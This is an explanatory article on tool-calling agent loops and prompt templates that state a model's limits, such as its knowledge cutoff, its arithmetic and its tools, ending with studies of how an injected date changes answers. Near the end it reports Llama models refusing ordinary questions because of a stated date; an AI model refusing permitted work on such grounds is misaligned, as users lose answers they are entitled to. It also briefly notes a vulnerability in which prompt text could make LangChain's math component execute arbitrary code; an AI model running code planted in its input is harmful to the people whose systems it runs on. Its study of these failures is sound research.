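# Language-model agents that look things up: prompt templates that state a model's limits, and the tool-calling loop

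## What the wrapper does and why a model needs one

A language-model agent that looks things up consists of a language model, which produces text, and an ordinary computer program around it, called the wrapper, scaffold or harness. To request a search or calculation, the model writes a line in an agreed format. The wrapper then runs the search or calculation and returns the result to the model. Chatbots with web search work this way, as do coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

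### A program that continues text

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a plausible continuation. *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "I went to the", for which "coffee shop" is a likely continuation. In another of its examples, the prompt pairs jazz with Louis Armstrong, then names country music and leaves the artist blank. The model will probably fill in the name of a country singer. The pattern in the prompt serves as an instruction, so the model needs no retraining. Models can answer questions in the same way, because the most likely text after a question is an answer. Further training on instructions and conversations makes this reliable enough for a product, but the output is still a continuation of the input.

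*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single call to the model. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words. The model produces new tokens, and software turns them back into text. Apart from chance in the sampling, the result depends only on the tokens of the current call and on what training left in the model's parameters, which is the model's memory, or "parametric knowledge" in the research papers.

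The context window is the largest number of tokens that one call can hold, input and output together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million for each of its latest models. GPT-4 started in 2023 with about 8,000 tokens. A few sentences from an encyclopedia now take up very little of the window, though an agent that makes hundreds of lookups can still fill it.

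A language model has "no memory between calls, and no loop", according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. To continue a conversation, the wrapper sends the whole history again with each call, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to do. The same guide adds that developers can write the earlier replies in this history themselves, and the model will continue from them. Anthropic also offers, as a beta feature, threads that store the conversation on its own servers and expire five minutes after the last request, though the model itself still has no memory between calls.

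### Old facts, long sums and invented answers

A model's training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 on data up to January 2026 and warns that its models may lack later information. Anthropic gives June 2026 for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. In December 2026, the training data for either of these two models is therefore about half a year out of date.

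A developer can fill such a gap by adding the missing information to the model's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a passage from Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 5 about export controls and a suspension that came after the model's cutoff. According to the passage, the model has this information "only from this notice" and should check for newer information when it can search. Each such notice covers only one question that the developer could foresee, so a general solution has to let the model look things up.

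Long arithmetic was the most obvious weakness of GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that people used for most of the early experiments. The news site The Decoder listed complex mathematics among the things it could not do. A model that answers directly has to write the leading digits of a product first, even though they depend on carries from the right. Models of 2026 calculate far better, partly because they write out intermediate work. But an interpreter for a language such as Python still gives the exact result with very little computation, which is reason enough to use one for arithmetic.

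Models also invent facts and state them confidently, which the field calls hallucination. OpenAI observed this in GPT-3 on tasks that needed obscure facts about the world. When a sentence calls for a date of death, the model supplies a date because that is what usually follows, and a wrong date reads as smoothly as a right one. The model could also write "I don't know", but something in the training or the prompt has to make that likely. Lookup makes a correct answer more likely by putting the correct sentence into the prompt before the model answers.

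### One question and one search

Suppose a user asks what year the architect of the Sydney Opera House died. The wrapper inserts the question into a prompt template, a fixed text with slots such as {question}. The fixed part might state that the model can consult Wikipedia by writing "Search:" and an article title, and that the reply will come on a line beginning with "Result:". Developers usually put standing instructions like these in the system prompt, which comes before the user's message and is not normally visible to the user.

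The model now writes "Search: Jørn Utzon". This is a tool call, text in an agreed format that requests an action from the wrapper. The architect's name came from the model's memory, and only the date needs a source. The wrapper fetches the article and adds two sentences, the tool result, to the prompt: "Jørn Utzon (9 April 1918 – 29 November 2008) was a Danish architect. He designed the Sydney Opera House." The wrapper then calls the model again, and this time the model writes "He died in 2008." This contains no tool call, so the wrapper shows it to the user and stops. Answering the question took two calls to the model and one to Wikipedia.

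After "Search: Jørn Utzon", the most plausible next line is a result, so a program that continues text will write one and make up the dates. The wrapper prevents this by setting "Result:" as a stop sequence, a string that ends generation, and then runs the real lookup.

Current interfaces replace the home-made format with native tool calling, a format that developers have trained the model on. Bolin shows that Codex sends a list of tools with each request, including each tool's name, description and permitted arguments. The model returns its tool call as a separate data object with an identifying number, and the wrapper sends back the output under the same number. The parts are the same as in the Utzon example, but the format is stricter.

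### How a model "prompts itself"

People sometimes say that such a model prompts itself. In the literal sense it does not, because the wrapper makes every call. But the model's output determines part of what the next prompt will contain, and Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, the paper that gave the loop its best-known form, write this down exactly. At step t the context is

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

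where each o is an observation (their name for what comes in from outside) and each a is an action by the model. In the example o₁ is the question, a₁ the search line and o₂ the two sentences about Utzon. Had the model written a different a₁, a different o₂ would have come back, and the second call would have continued a different text.

The paper also lets the model write "thoughts", such as a note on what to search for next. A thought doesn't call a tool or return an observation. It only changes the context to cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where âₜ is the thought, so thoughts are the best candidate for the term "self-prompting".

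Because the wrapper appends every step to the prompt, the total number of tokens it sends grows quadratically with the number of calls. If the first prompt has p tokens and each step adds k, then n calls send np + kn(n − 1)/2 tokens. With a first prompt of 2,000 tokens, 500 more per step and twenty calls, the last prompt has 11,500 tokens, but the wrapper has sent 135,000 in total. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in Codex and explains how OpenAI handles it. Each new prompt begins with the old one unchanged, so the servers can reuse earlier computation, and the computation needed to run the model then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the model wrote a summary of the history, which became the prompt for the rest of the conversation.

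### From a trained browser to a prompted one

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. About six months earlier, researchers at Facebook had trained a model with access to a search engine. At each step, GPT-3 received a written summary of the browser's state and issued one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the only record of earlier steps. When browsing ended, the model composed its answer from the question and the passages it had quoted.

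Human graders preferred the best version's answers 56% of the time over those of the people who had demonstrated the browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit. That version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a second model, trained on human preferences, scored highest, so browsing alone does not explain the result. OpenAI cautioned that the model sometimes quoted unreliable sources and that citations make an answer seem authoritative when it may not deserve to.

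*WebGPT* argued that a model trained only on ordinary text could not use the browser without further training, because it had never seen the format of the commands. The project therefore collected about 6,000 human demonstrations. Within a year, researchers had found that they could explain the format in the prompt instead, which took much less work.

In autumn 2022 the AI researcher Sergey Karayev wrote a prompt that got GPT-3 to answer questions by writing small Python programs, and he connected the model to an interpreter that ran them. The Decoder reported that this let the model solve harder mathematical problems and fetch current stock prices. Karayev strongly advised people not to try it on their own computers, because the model might write a program that wiped the disk. Other experimenters at the time worked by hand with prompts that began "You are GPT-3" and then listed what the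 model could not do.

*ReAct* followed in October. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, between one and six worked examples, depending on the task, without changing its parameters. For factual questions the examples included Wikipedia searches, and the model picked up the format from them. This weakens the argument that models need thousands of demonstrations, at least for large models and simple commands. Smaller models prompted in the same way did worse with *ReAct* than with any of the simpler methods in the comparison, but after training on 3,000 successful runs they did best with it. Training was again the way to make tool use reliable, and from 2023 developers increasingly trained the models they sold to use tools.

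### Scaffolds, harnesses and a comparison with computers

By 2023 people were calling these systems "scaffolded" models. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, defines scaffolding as code built around a language model to extend its abilities, normally without changing the model's internals. The site calls the term's origin unclear and names Wu and colleagues' *PromptChainer* as an early use. That attribution looks weak, because the paper uses "scaffolds" to mean the help its interface gives to a person writing a chain of prompts, for instance in forming an idea of what the model can do.

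In 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge preferred the term "scaffolded" to "agentized" because a program can call a model many times, for example to summarise a book, without being an agent. He compared the system to a computer in which the model is the processor, the prompt is the working memory, and the wrapper's code is the program. An external database is the disk, and tools are the drivers that connect the computer to its printer or screen. Counting one token as one bit, he compared GPT-4's 8,000-token context window to the memory of a home computer from the early 1980s. Context windows in 2026 are well over a hundred times larger.

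The comparison explains well why so much depends on the wrapper, since a processor without a program does nothing of interest. It fails on reliability, as Millidge said himself. A processor's instruction has one correct outcome, while "summarise this text" has many acceptable ones, and the same model may return a different summary on a second attempt. The prompt also does not separate commands from data, because instructions and retrieved sentences arrive as one stream of text. Millidge saw the system prompt as only the beginning of a protected region. One reader objected that the context window resembles a processor's registers more than its main memory, because the model works on it directly, and Millidge agreed that the best analogy was unsettled.

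Since then, the term "harness" has become more common. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for the software and settings through which a model receives context and uses tools. The term is still used loosely. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) is stricter, requiring a loop, an interface to tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. A bare wrapper that appends every Wikipedia result to a growing prompt would not qualify because it doesn't manage the context.

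### The same loop in 2026

The control flow has hardly changed since *ReAct*, whichever of these names is used. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one main loop shared by the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. Each pass assembles the context, calls the model, runs the tool it requests, collects the result and checks whether the history has grown too long. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer instead of a tool request. The coding agent in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) runs what the paper still calls the ReAct loop.

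That agent has more tools than *ReAct*, which had a few ways of reading Wikipedia. It can read, write and search files, fetch web pages and run any shell command. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a request to repair failing tests. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures, then reads two files, edits one, requests another test run and reports that the tests pass. Larger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls, and the loop runs until the model stops requesting them unless the developer sets a limit. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same few lines of control flow to robots, whose tools include navigation and grasping. The model may issue only one call per turn in that setting, because the consequences of a physical movement are hard to predict and the next decision depends on them.

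## Writing a template that states what the model cannot do

The best known of the hand-operated "You are GPT-3" prompts came from Riley Goodside, a data scientist who posted his experiments with the model on Twitter. On 10 September 2022, he showed a prompt that opened with "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math" and then offered the model a Python interpreter (Goodside, 2022). GPT-3 wrote code, and Goodside did the wrapper's work himself by pasting the code into Python and the output back into the prompt. When a reader asked whether GPT-3 was really using Python, Goodside replied that the model could try to predict the output itself but would get it wrong. He wanted it "to recognize what it cannot do and use tools, as we do".

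Goodside did not present the arrangement as new. One reader had seen something similar months earlier, using JavaScript, on the message boards of EleutherAI, a group of open-source AI researchers. Goodside thought his version might be new in using only a written instruction, without training the model on examples of tool use. *WebGPT* had needed about 6,000 demonstrations, though a browser is also harder to operate than a calculator.

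### The parts of the prompt

The prompt is about 120 words long. It opens with the claim that GPT-3 can't do maths, an exaggeration that Goodside corrected in the next sentence. The model can do basic maths and has memorized a great deal, but it can't do calculations "that a human could not do in their head". A language model can use a boundary in this form because its training text contains a lot about what people find easy and hard. A numerical rule, such as "use Python for anything above 1,000", would work worse despite looking more exact, because it would send 2,000 + 1 to the interpreter and leave 997 × 983 to the model.

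Goodside's template next mentions the model's "annoying tendency to just make up highly specific, but wrong, answers". Weak arithmetic would do little harm if GPT-3 left hard questions blank, but it gave a seven-digit product instead. Goodside's sentence presumably made such an answer less likely, since few writers complain about invented numbers and then supply one.

The template then introduces a tool to make up for these failings: "So we hooked you up to a Python 3 kernel". A kernel is a running copy of Python that executes code and returns whatever the code prints. The template states that the model only has to use the right format and "we" will do the rest.

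Goodside gave two formats. For a question with a hard calculation, the model writes a block of Python that "prints what you need to know". A block for the output and a line for the answer follow the code. The code has to print its result because a program that computes a number without printing it returns nothing. For any other question, the answer directly follows the question. Placeholders such as ${Answer} show what belongs in each position.

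The short format lets the model answer easy questions, such as the capital of France, without writing a program. But the model has to judge the difficulty before it has written anything, because its first token begins either a block of code or the word "Answer". Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, pointed out that a judgment made in the first token has to come from a single pass through the network. *ReAct*, which appeared a month after Goodside's thread, introduced written thoughts that gave the model room to work out what it needed before it chose.

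### The template and its slot

LangChain, a software library for building wrappers, turned the prompt into a template that any program could fill. The template ends with a solved example, in which the question is 37593 * 67, the code is print(37593 * 67), and both the output and the answer are 2518731. After the example comes the slot for the user's question. The last lines look like this before the wrapper fills the slot:

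```
Answer: 2518731

Question: {question}
```

and like this afterwards:

```
Answer: 2518731

Question: What is 8114 * 392?
```

Everything above these lines stays the same from one question to the next. The model is now likely to continue with a block of Python containing print(8114 * 392). The wrapper runs it, inserts 3180688 as the output and calls the model again for the answer.

The template contains two kinds of placeholder. The wrapper fills in {question}, while the model reads ${Answer} and the others as descriptions of what to write. LangChain's formatting step treats anything in single braces as a slot to fill, so the stored template doubles the braces around the model's placeholders, as in ${{Answer}}, and formatting turns them into single ones. A developer who forgets to double them gets an error about a missing value or a prompt with text missing.

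Goodside called his prompt zero-shot because it had no solved examples. LangChain's version includes one, the multiplication, which makes it one-shot. An example shows the format more exactly than a description, but it can also mislead. Reynolds and McDonell tested prompts for translating French into English and found that a single example sometimes lowered the score, because GPT-3 treated the example's content as part of the text to be continued. LangChain's example shows only the hard format. That is reasonable for a component meant for arithmetic, but a general assistant would also need an example of a question that requires no tool.

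The template also determines how much power the model gets. Goodside told his readers to run the prompt only inside a security sandbox, since it "will gladly delete your hard drive if asked". LangChain's component passed the model's code to Python's exec function, which runs any Python program. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records that in versions up to 0.0.131 an attacker could use the text of a prompt to run arbitrary code. A later version of the template, reproduced by the code-documentation site Supermodel Tools, keeps the multiplication example and adds the fifth root of 37593. In this version, the model writes only an expression for numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions, which is all the arithmetic requires.

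LangChain's *LLMMathChain* page now marks the component as deprecated and offers a replacement that uses native tool calling. The tool-calling interface handles the format, which took up about a third of Goodside's prompt, but the developer still has to write the statement of limits.

### An IPython session in place of a list of rules

In October 2022, Goodside published a longer prompt that also began with "You are GPT-3". Willison (2022), in *You are GPT-3*, called it a "genius piece of prompt design" and noted that it added string operations and Wikipedia lookup to accurate arithmetic. String operations such as reversing a word are hard for a model because it receives text as tokens, which usually cover several letters each. Goodside again pasted the commands and their results back and forth by hand.

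The new prompt imitated a session in IPython, an interactive version of Python that labels commands In [1], In [2] and results Out[1], Out[2], and so on. Goodside set "Out[" as the stop sequence, so generation stopped after the model wrote a command, at the point where the real result belonged.

He explained the choice with Reynolds and McDonell's term "memetic proxy", a familiar character or situation that stands in for a set of instructions. In one of their examples, a user wants GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes. A prompt that lists these wishes might produce a comic dialogue in which the model always finds the user wrong and grows increasingly exasperated. Reynolds and McDonell expected a conversation between a teacher and a student to work more reliably, because people already associate the wanted behaviour with that situation.

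An IPython session does the same for tool use. Describing the behaviour would take a long list of rules: issue one command at a time, write valid Python, import a library before using it, wait for the result, reuse earlier variables, and correct the command if it returns an error. Programmers have posted many transcripts in which all of this happens, so a model that continues such a transcript plausibly will do most of it without being told. Reynolds and McDonell argued that a good prompt should also be inconsistent with undesired continuations. The session excludes much of what the developer doesn't want, since an essay, for example, is very unlikely to follow an In [3] label.

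Few measurements support this theory. Reynolds and McDonell tested one task on two of the smaller GPT-3 models. On the larger model, a prompt that introduced a "masterful French translator", which is a memetic proxy, scored 32.9 without any examples, while OpenAI's original layout with ten examples scored 27.9. On the smaller model the scores were 26.5 and 25.1. But a prompt with only the names of the languages and a colon did about as well as the translator prompt on the larger model, at 33.3, and OpenAI's own result with 64 examples was higher than all of these, at 38.3. So a proxy can replace a handful of examples, at least in translation, but the experiment doesn't show that it beats a plain and unambiguous layout. Nobody compared the IPython prompt with a list of rules.

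A proxy also brings in other features of the situation it evokes. Reynolds and McDonell suggested asking the model how Gandhi or Ayn Rand would answer a moral question, instead of listing criteria, and noted that each would come with complex biases. An IPython session includes results as well as code, which is why Goodside needed the stop sequence.

Goodside described his examples as mildly cherry-picked, said the prompt was easy to stump, and thought it had too many silent conditions. By "silent conditions" he probably meant decisions the model had to make without writing anything down, such as whether a question needed Wikipedia, Python or neither. Each limit added to a template adds another such decision.

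### "It is the future" and the date slot

Goodside had already described a Wikipedia lookup in his September thread. The wrapper would search for a keyword, give the article and the question to a second instance of GPT-3, and put the second instance's answer into the first one's prompt. This kept the article out of the main prompt, which mattered when context windows were small. He had also connected the model to Google's results, with a prompt that began "You are GPT-3. It is the future." and then told the model to find out whether the singer Harry Styles was single.

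"It is the future" is a statement of the model's limits. Training text is full of answers that were right when written but may now be out of date, and nothing in a prompt from the same period makes them less plausible. Setting the text in the future makes a remembered answer a less plausible reply and a search a more plausible one. But the sentence doesn't specify how far in the future, so the model can't tell from it whether its training data covers last year's elections, or which year "last year" means.

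Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat applications, which now include both the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date. The prompt of 1 September 2026, printed in English in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), gives the end of June 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. The model should answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would when talking to someone from {{currentDateTime}}. The wrapper replaces that slot with the actual date and time, so in a conversation on 5 December the model can work out that its knowledge is about five months out of date.

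This sentence also uses a memetic proxy. Anthropic described a situation that readers know from fiction and ordinary life, in which a well-informed person meets someone from a later date. The first person would still give the boiling point of water without hesitation, but would be careful about naming a prime minister and would not insist that nothing had happened since June. Anthropic could instead have listed which kinds of knowledge expire and how fast.

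Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the date slot appears only once in the Fable 5.1 prompt, a few lines from the end, and thought this made sense for caching. If the time were on the first line, the server would have to reprocess thousands of words of identical instructions for every new conversation instead of reusing its earlier computation.

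### A limit and what to do about it

Goodside's prompt gave GPT-3 one way around its limits, the Python kernel. In the Claude prompts, nearly every limit comes with an action, and often with a second action in case the first is impossible. When a user asks about current events, Fable 5.1 should give its latest information from before the cutoff, mention that it may be out of date, and suggest web search. It should neither confirm nor deny a claim about later events that it can't check. It should mention its June 2026 cutoff only when it is relevant.

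In the same passage, Anthropic also addresses the invented answers that annoyed Goodside. If the model gives a web address, identifier, figure or name that it can't verify, it should say so at that point, and if it has no real basis for one, it should say that it doesn't know. These instructions are more specific than Goodside's general description because they name the kinds of detail that the model may invent. The passage also covers users' names, which the model should not guess from an email address.

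Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the most complete example, in its instructions for questions about a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine. If neither the child's age nor weight is given, the model asks for both. If web search is available, it finds the product's label and confirms it against an official copy. If search is unavailable or the label can't be found, the model should not give "a number from memory" and should refer the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Anthropic's stated reason is that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. The same instructions work with and without search, and in either case the model doesn't have to judge whether its memory is good enough.

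Giving reasons helps with other rules too. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Drew Breunig (2026) compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The older prompt discouraged bullet points without explaining why, and he thinks this is partly why Fable 5 packed short, list-like points into dense paragraphs. The newer prompt allows lists where they help and explains that formatting can seem too formal in a personal conversation. Breunig did not test this rule separately, so how much it contributed to the problem is his judgement. But a reason gives the model information it can use in cases the rule's author did not foresee.

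For questions about Anthropic's own products, the prompts list some facts and end the list with "Claude's product knowledge ends here". They also state that the model has no access to the documentation, that details may have changed, and that it should not explain how to use the applications. The model should refer users to the support site for prices and message limits, and to the developer documentation for programming questions. A firm boundary makes sense for product questions because a model trained on text about many chat applications could easily describe a plausible settings menu that Anthropic's applications don't have.

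In the prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, though, the boundary contradicts the paragraph just before it, which tells the model that it can search the documentation of one product, Claude Tag. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes the version that it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In those chats the model presumably can't carry out the search. Mistakes like this are easy to make when several people add sentences to one template and the available tools vary from chat to chat.

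A general cutoff sentence only tells the model that it may lack information about recent events. For an important event, the developer can add a notice that says what happened, as Anthropic did in the Opus 5 prompt for the suspension of two models in June 2026. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published the same day, 9 November, has no such notice, although that model's knowledge ends four months earlier. If a user asks Opus 4.7 about the suspension without web search, the model should therefore neither confirm nor deny it. The developer has to write each notice and add it to the prompt of every model that needs it.

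### When the model wrongly thinks it lacks a tool

Statements of limits can also be too strong. Assistants may have dozens of tools, and describing all of them in every prompt uses up tokens, so some wrappers show the model only a few and let it search for the rest. A model that checks only the visible list will tell users it can't see their calendar, even though a search would have found the tool for it.

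In April 2026, Anthropic added a rule to the Opus 4.7 prompt that the model may say "I don't have access to X" only after a tool called tool_search has found nothing suitable (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). The 9 November version, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), begins with the fact that "the visible tool list is partial". It tells the model to treat a search for tools as free and explains that one request may need two tools. To answer "did my team win last night", for example, the model has to find out which team the user follows and then find a tool that fetches the score.

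Goodside had to get GPT-3 to treat a task as impossible, while Anthropic has to keep the model here from doing so too early. A template can do both if it separates what the model can't do alone from what the whole system can't do. "You cannot see the user's calendar" may be true of the model but false of the system. The template can instead say "You can see the calendar only through a tool, which you may have to search for," which is true of both.

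The published prompts leave out most of the instructions for individual tools. Anthropic says that chats with web search turned on use other versions, which it does not publish. The published prompt also no longer mentioned a tool for ending conversations, but when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules. It attributed them to extra blocks that the wrapper adds for whichever features are switched on, including memory, web search and file creation. This is weak evidence, because a model could make up a description of its own prompt, but it fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions. In April, Willison had asked Opus 4.7 to list its tools, and it listed 23, with descriptions that Anthropic had not published either.

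A developer can therefore learn from the published prompts how to state limits, but they are poor examples of how to describe tools. Anthropic's updates to these prompts do not apply to its API, so a developer who builds on Claude directly has to supply the date, cutoff and list of missing abilities in their own wrapper.

The newest dated prompts, for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7, are from 9 November 2026. They name Claude Fable 5.2 as a current model, but Anthropic does not seem to have published a prompt for it by early December.

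### Writing and maintaining the template

The developer can begin with the limits that affect the questions users will ask. For an assistant that answers historical questions, a warning about invented citations matters more than a cutoff date. The template should then give the model one action for each limit that uses the tool, and another for when the tool is missing or finds nothing. The following pairs cover most assistants that look things up.

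| Limit | If a suitable tool is available | If there is none, or it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the cutoff | Search for them | Give the last known answer and its date |
| Long calculations | Run code or use a calculator | Write out the steps and mark the result as unchecked |
| Exact figures, names and addresses | Find a source | Say that the detail is unconfirmed, or that the model doesn't know |
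| The user's files, calendar or location | Open them, or search for a tool that can | Ask the user |
| Facts where an error could injure someone | Read the official source | Give no figure and name someone who can help |

A template for an assistant with Wikipedia as its only tool could look like this:

```
You are {model_name}, answering questions with the help of Wikipedia.
Your own knowledge is unreliable for anything after {cutoff}, and you
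sometimes get exact dates and figures wrong.
```

To look something up, write "Search:" and an article title on a line
of its own. A few sentences from the article will follow on a line
that begins with "Result:". You cannot open other websites.

If Wikipedia does not settle the question, tell the user what you
searched for, and mark anything you add from memory as unconfirmed.

Today is {today}.
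Question: {question}
```

With native tool calling, the second paragraph would shrink to its last sentence, because the interface supplies the format. The other paragraphs would stay.

The wrapper fills the four slots from different places. It takes {question} from the user and {today} from the computer's clock, and both go at the end so that the rest of the prompt can stay in the cache. The values of {model_name} and {cutoff} should come from the same setting that selects the model, since a developer who changes one by hand will eventually forget the other. If there are several tools, their list becomes a slot too, and the wrapper should build it from the tools switched on in the current chat. The sentence about other websites then has to depend on that list. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a practitioner's guide, describes an audit of one set of instruction files that found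 a date written in as fixed text, which gave every session the wrong day.

Before using the template, the wrapper should check that no slot is empty or still contains a literal {today}. A model can't reliably detect the mistake, and it may fill in a date that its training makes likely.

Facts in the fixed text go out of date soonest. Anthropic's Opus 5 prompt of 30 October 2026 lists Fable 5.1 as the current Fable model. Ten days later, the company had to replace it with Fable 5.2 in the product list and model identifiers, and add Fable 5.2 to a passage about redirected requests. A new model can also make a correction unnecessary. The prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the president of the United States, because the model might otherwise have denied it. Willison noted that Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose knowledge reaches January 2026.

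Rules about behaviour are harder to keep current because nobody can look up when they stop being needed. The Opus 4.6 prompt told the model to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic removed the rule for Opus 4.7, presumably because the model had lost the habit, and brought it back for Fable 5.1. Breunig calls it a hot fix, a quick prompt repair for something training had not fixed. A developer who deletes such a rule should keep a copy of it.

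Detailed rules can do damage when a newer model follows them more closely. The Fable 5 prompt prescribed numbers of tool calls for simple and complex questions, according to an unofficial copy that includes sections Anthropic does not publish. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced these numbers with one sentence that asks for as many calls as a good answer needs. Breunig suspects that the model had been taking the numbers too literally. He also describes a reviewer, Mike Taylor, who got terrible slides from Fable with an existing set of instructions and much better slides after deleting a good part of the instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes a similar problem with the company's coding agent. Its prompt once set strict rules on code comments, and those rules were wrong for some requests. Anthropic now also publishes guides for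 individual models, such as *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which covers changes to the wrapper as well as to the prompt.

A statement of limits can become outdated in the same way. If a wrapper sent Goodside's template to a 2026 model, the model name and the claim about maths would both be wrong, and a model that follows instructions closely might run Python for sums it could do without help. Breunig recommends measuring how each new model affects a system. For a lookup template, four questions are enough to start with: one the model can answer from memory, one about an event after the cutoff, one that needs a long calculation, and one that none of the tools can answer. Because the output varies, the developer runs the questions several times with the full template and several times with each limit removed in turn. If removing a limit makes no difference on the new model, the developer can consider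 deleting it, unless it guards against an error too rare or too harmful to judge from a small test.

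## Whether stated dates, cutoffs and tool lists change the answers

A sentence in a template can supply a fact for the answer, such as today's date. It can also change how the model presents its answer, for instance by leading it to warn that the information may be old, or change what the model does, such as whether it calls a tool or answers at all. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found large changes in how models presented their answers. Whether models used a stated fact depended on where it appeared in the prompt. Changes in what the models did were less common, and some were unwanted.

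### Another date flips answers in both directions

Many open models come with a chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the model's input. Templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM and others insert a date, usually today's, before the user's message, even when it is irrelevant to the question. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured how this date affects the answers. They gave six open models of 3 to 24 billion parameters four kinds of test: multiple-choice questions, maths word problems, short Python programs, and writing tasks with format rules that a program can check. Each model answered 96 questions per test under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a question with the same date gave identical text, and any difference came from the date.

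Between two of these dates, the answers to a median of 6.6% of the questions switched between right and wrong, while accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 points. One question asked Llama-3.2-3B for the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic modulo 2. With the date 10 February 2025, the model calculated 1² + 1 = 2, treated 2 as nonzero and answered that there were no zeros. With 12 February, it correctly treated 2 as zero and chose the right answer.

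Average accuracy shows little of this because answers flip in both directions. Suppose that, on a test of n questions, r answers change from right to wrong and w change from wrong to right. The share of flipped answers is (r + w)/n, but accuracy changes by only |r − w|/n. An irrelevant date shouldn't favour right answers over wrong ones, so r and w come out similar. If each flip were a fair coin toss, six flips in 96 questions would leave an average imbalance of 1.9 questions, or 2.0 points of accuracy, which is close to the measured 2.3. SmolLM3, the least stable model, flipped 20.5% of its programming answers, or about 20 questions. If those flips were coin tosses, its score would change by about 3.7 points on average, and the measured change was 3.5.

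Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models with every date in 2024 as the stated date. The gap between a model's best and worst date reached 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on maths. These gaps compare the extremes of a whole year, though, and for Llama 3.1 8B on one multiple-choice test, the standard deviation across the year was less than one point. A date that raised a model's score on one test was about as likely to lower it on another. Scores for GPT-5.1, which receives the date from OpenAI's servers, also varied by up to 4 points within one week of December 2025.

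In these tests, changing the date mostly affected answers at random, and other small changes do the same. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reworded the system prompt in six ways, accuracy varied as much as it had across the year's dates. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day flipped a median 4.3% of answers, while changing how many questions the computer processed together flipped 4.2%.

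Some answers will change after any edit to a template. A developer who tests a template by deleting one limit at a time therefore learns very little if one answer in four changes. It helps to run the same questions with an irrelevant edit, such as a different date, and to keep a limit only if deleting it changes clearly more answers than the irrelevant edit does, or makes answers consistently worse.

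### The cutoff line above the date

In the study by Zahran and colleagues, the template for the two Llama models gives their knowledge cutoff, December 2023, directly above the date. A search through about 3.7 million dates, from the year 0 to 9999, found some that lowered scores sharply. Llama-3.2-3B lost 18.8 points on the multiple-choice questions with the date 25 February 1941, and 20.8 points on the format test with 28 September 1963. Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points with a date in the year 3846. The other four models had no statistically significant losses.

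Zahran and colleagues read 41 answers from Llama-3.2-3B that had turned from right to wrong under such dates, and 25 of them were refusals. A few refusals gave the date as the reason. In another case, the model did the task but first objected that 1 July 1963 was not a valid date, and the commas in its objection broke an instruction not to use commas. Most of the knowledge was still there. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters instead of letting the model write, the loss for 1941 shrank from 18.8 to 5.2 points.

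They then edited the cutoff line of Llama-3.2-3B and kept the damaging dates:

| Cutoff line | Points lost on multiple choice (date in 1941) | Points lost on the format test (date in 1963) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, as shipped | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |

The contradiction between a 2023 data cutoff and a current date in 1941 explains at most part of the model's refusals and the resulting loss. Moving the cutoff to 1900 removes the contradiction and most of the loss, but moving it to the year 3000 keeps the contradiction and still shrinks the loss by 40% to 61%. The date that hurt Llama-3.1-8B most comes long after its cutoff, and the templates of the other four models also state a cutoff without causing such refusals. Each figure rests on only 96 questions, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

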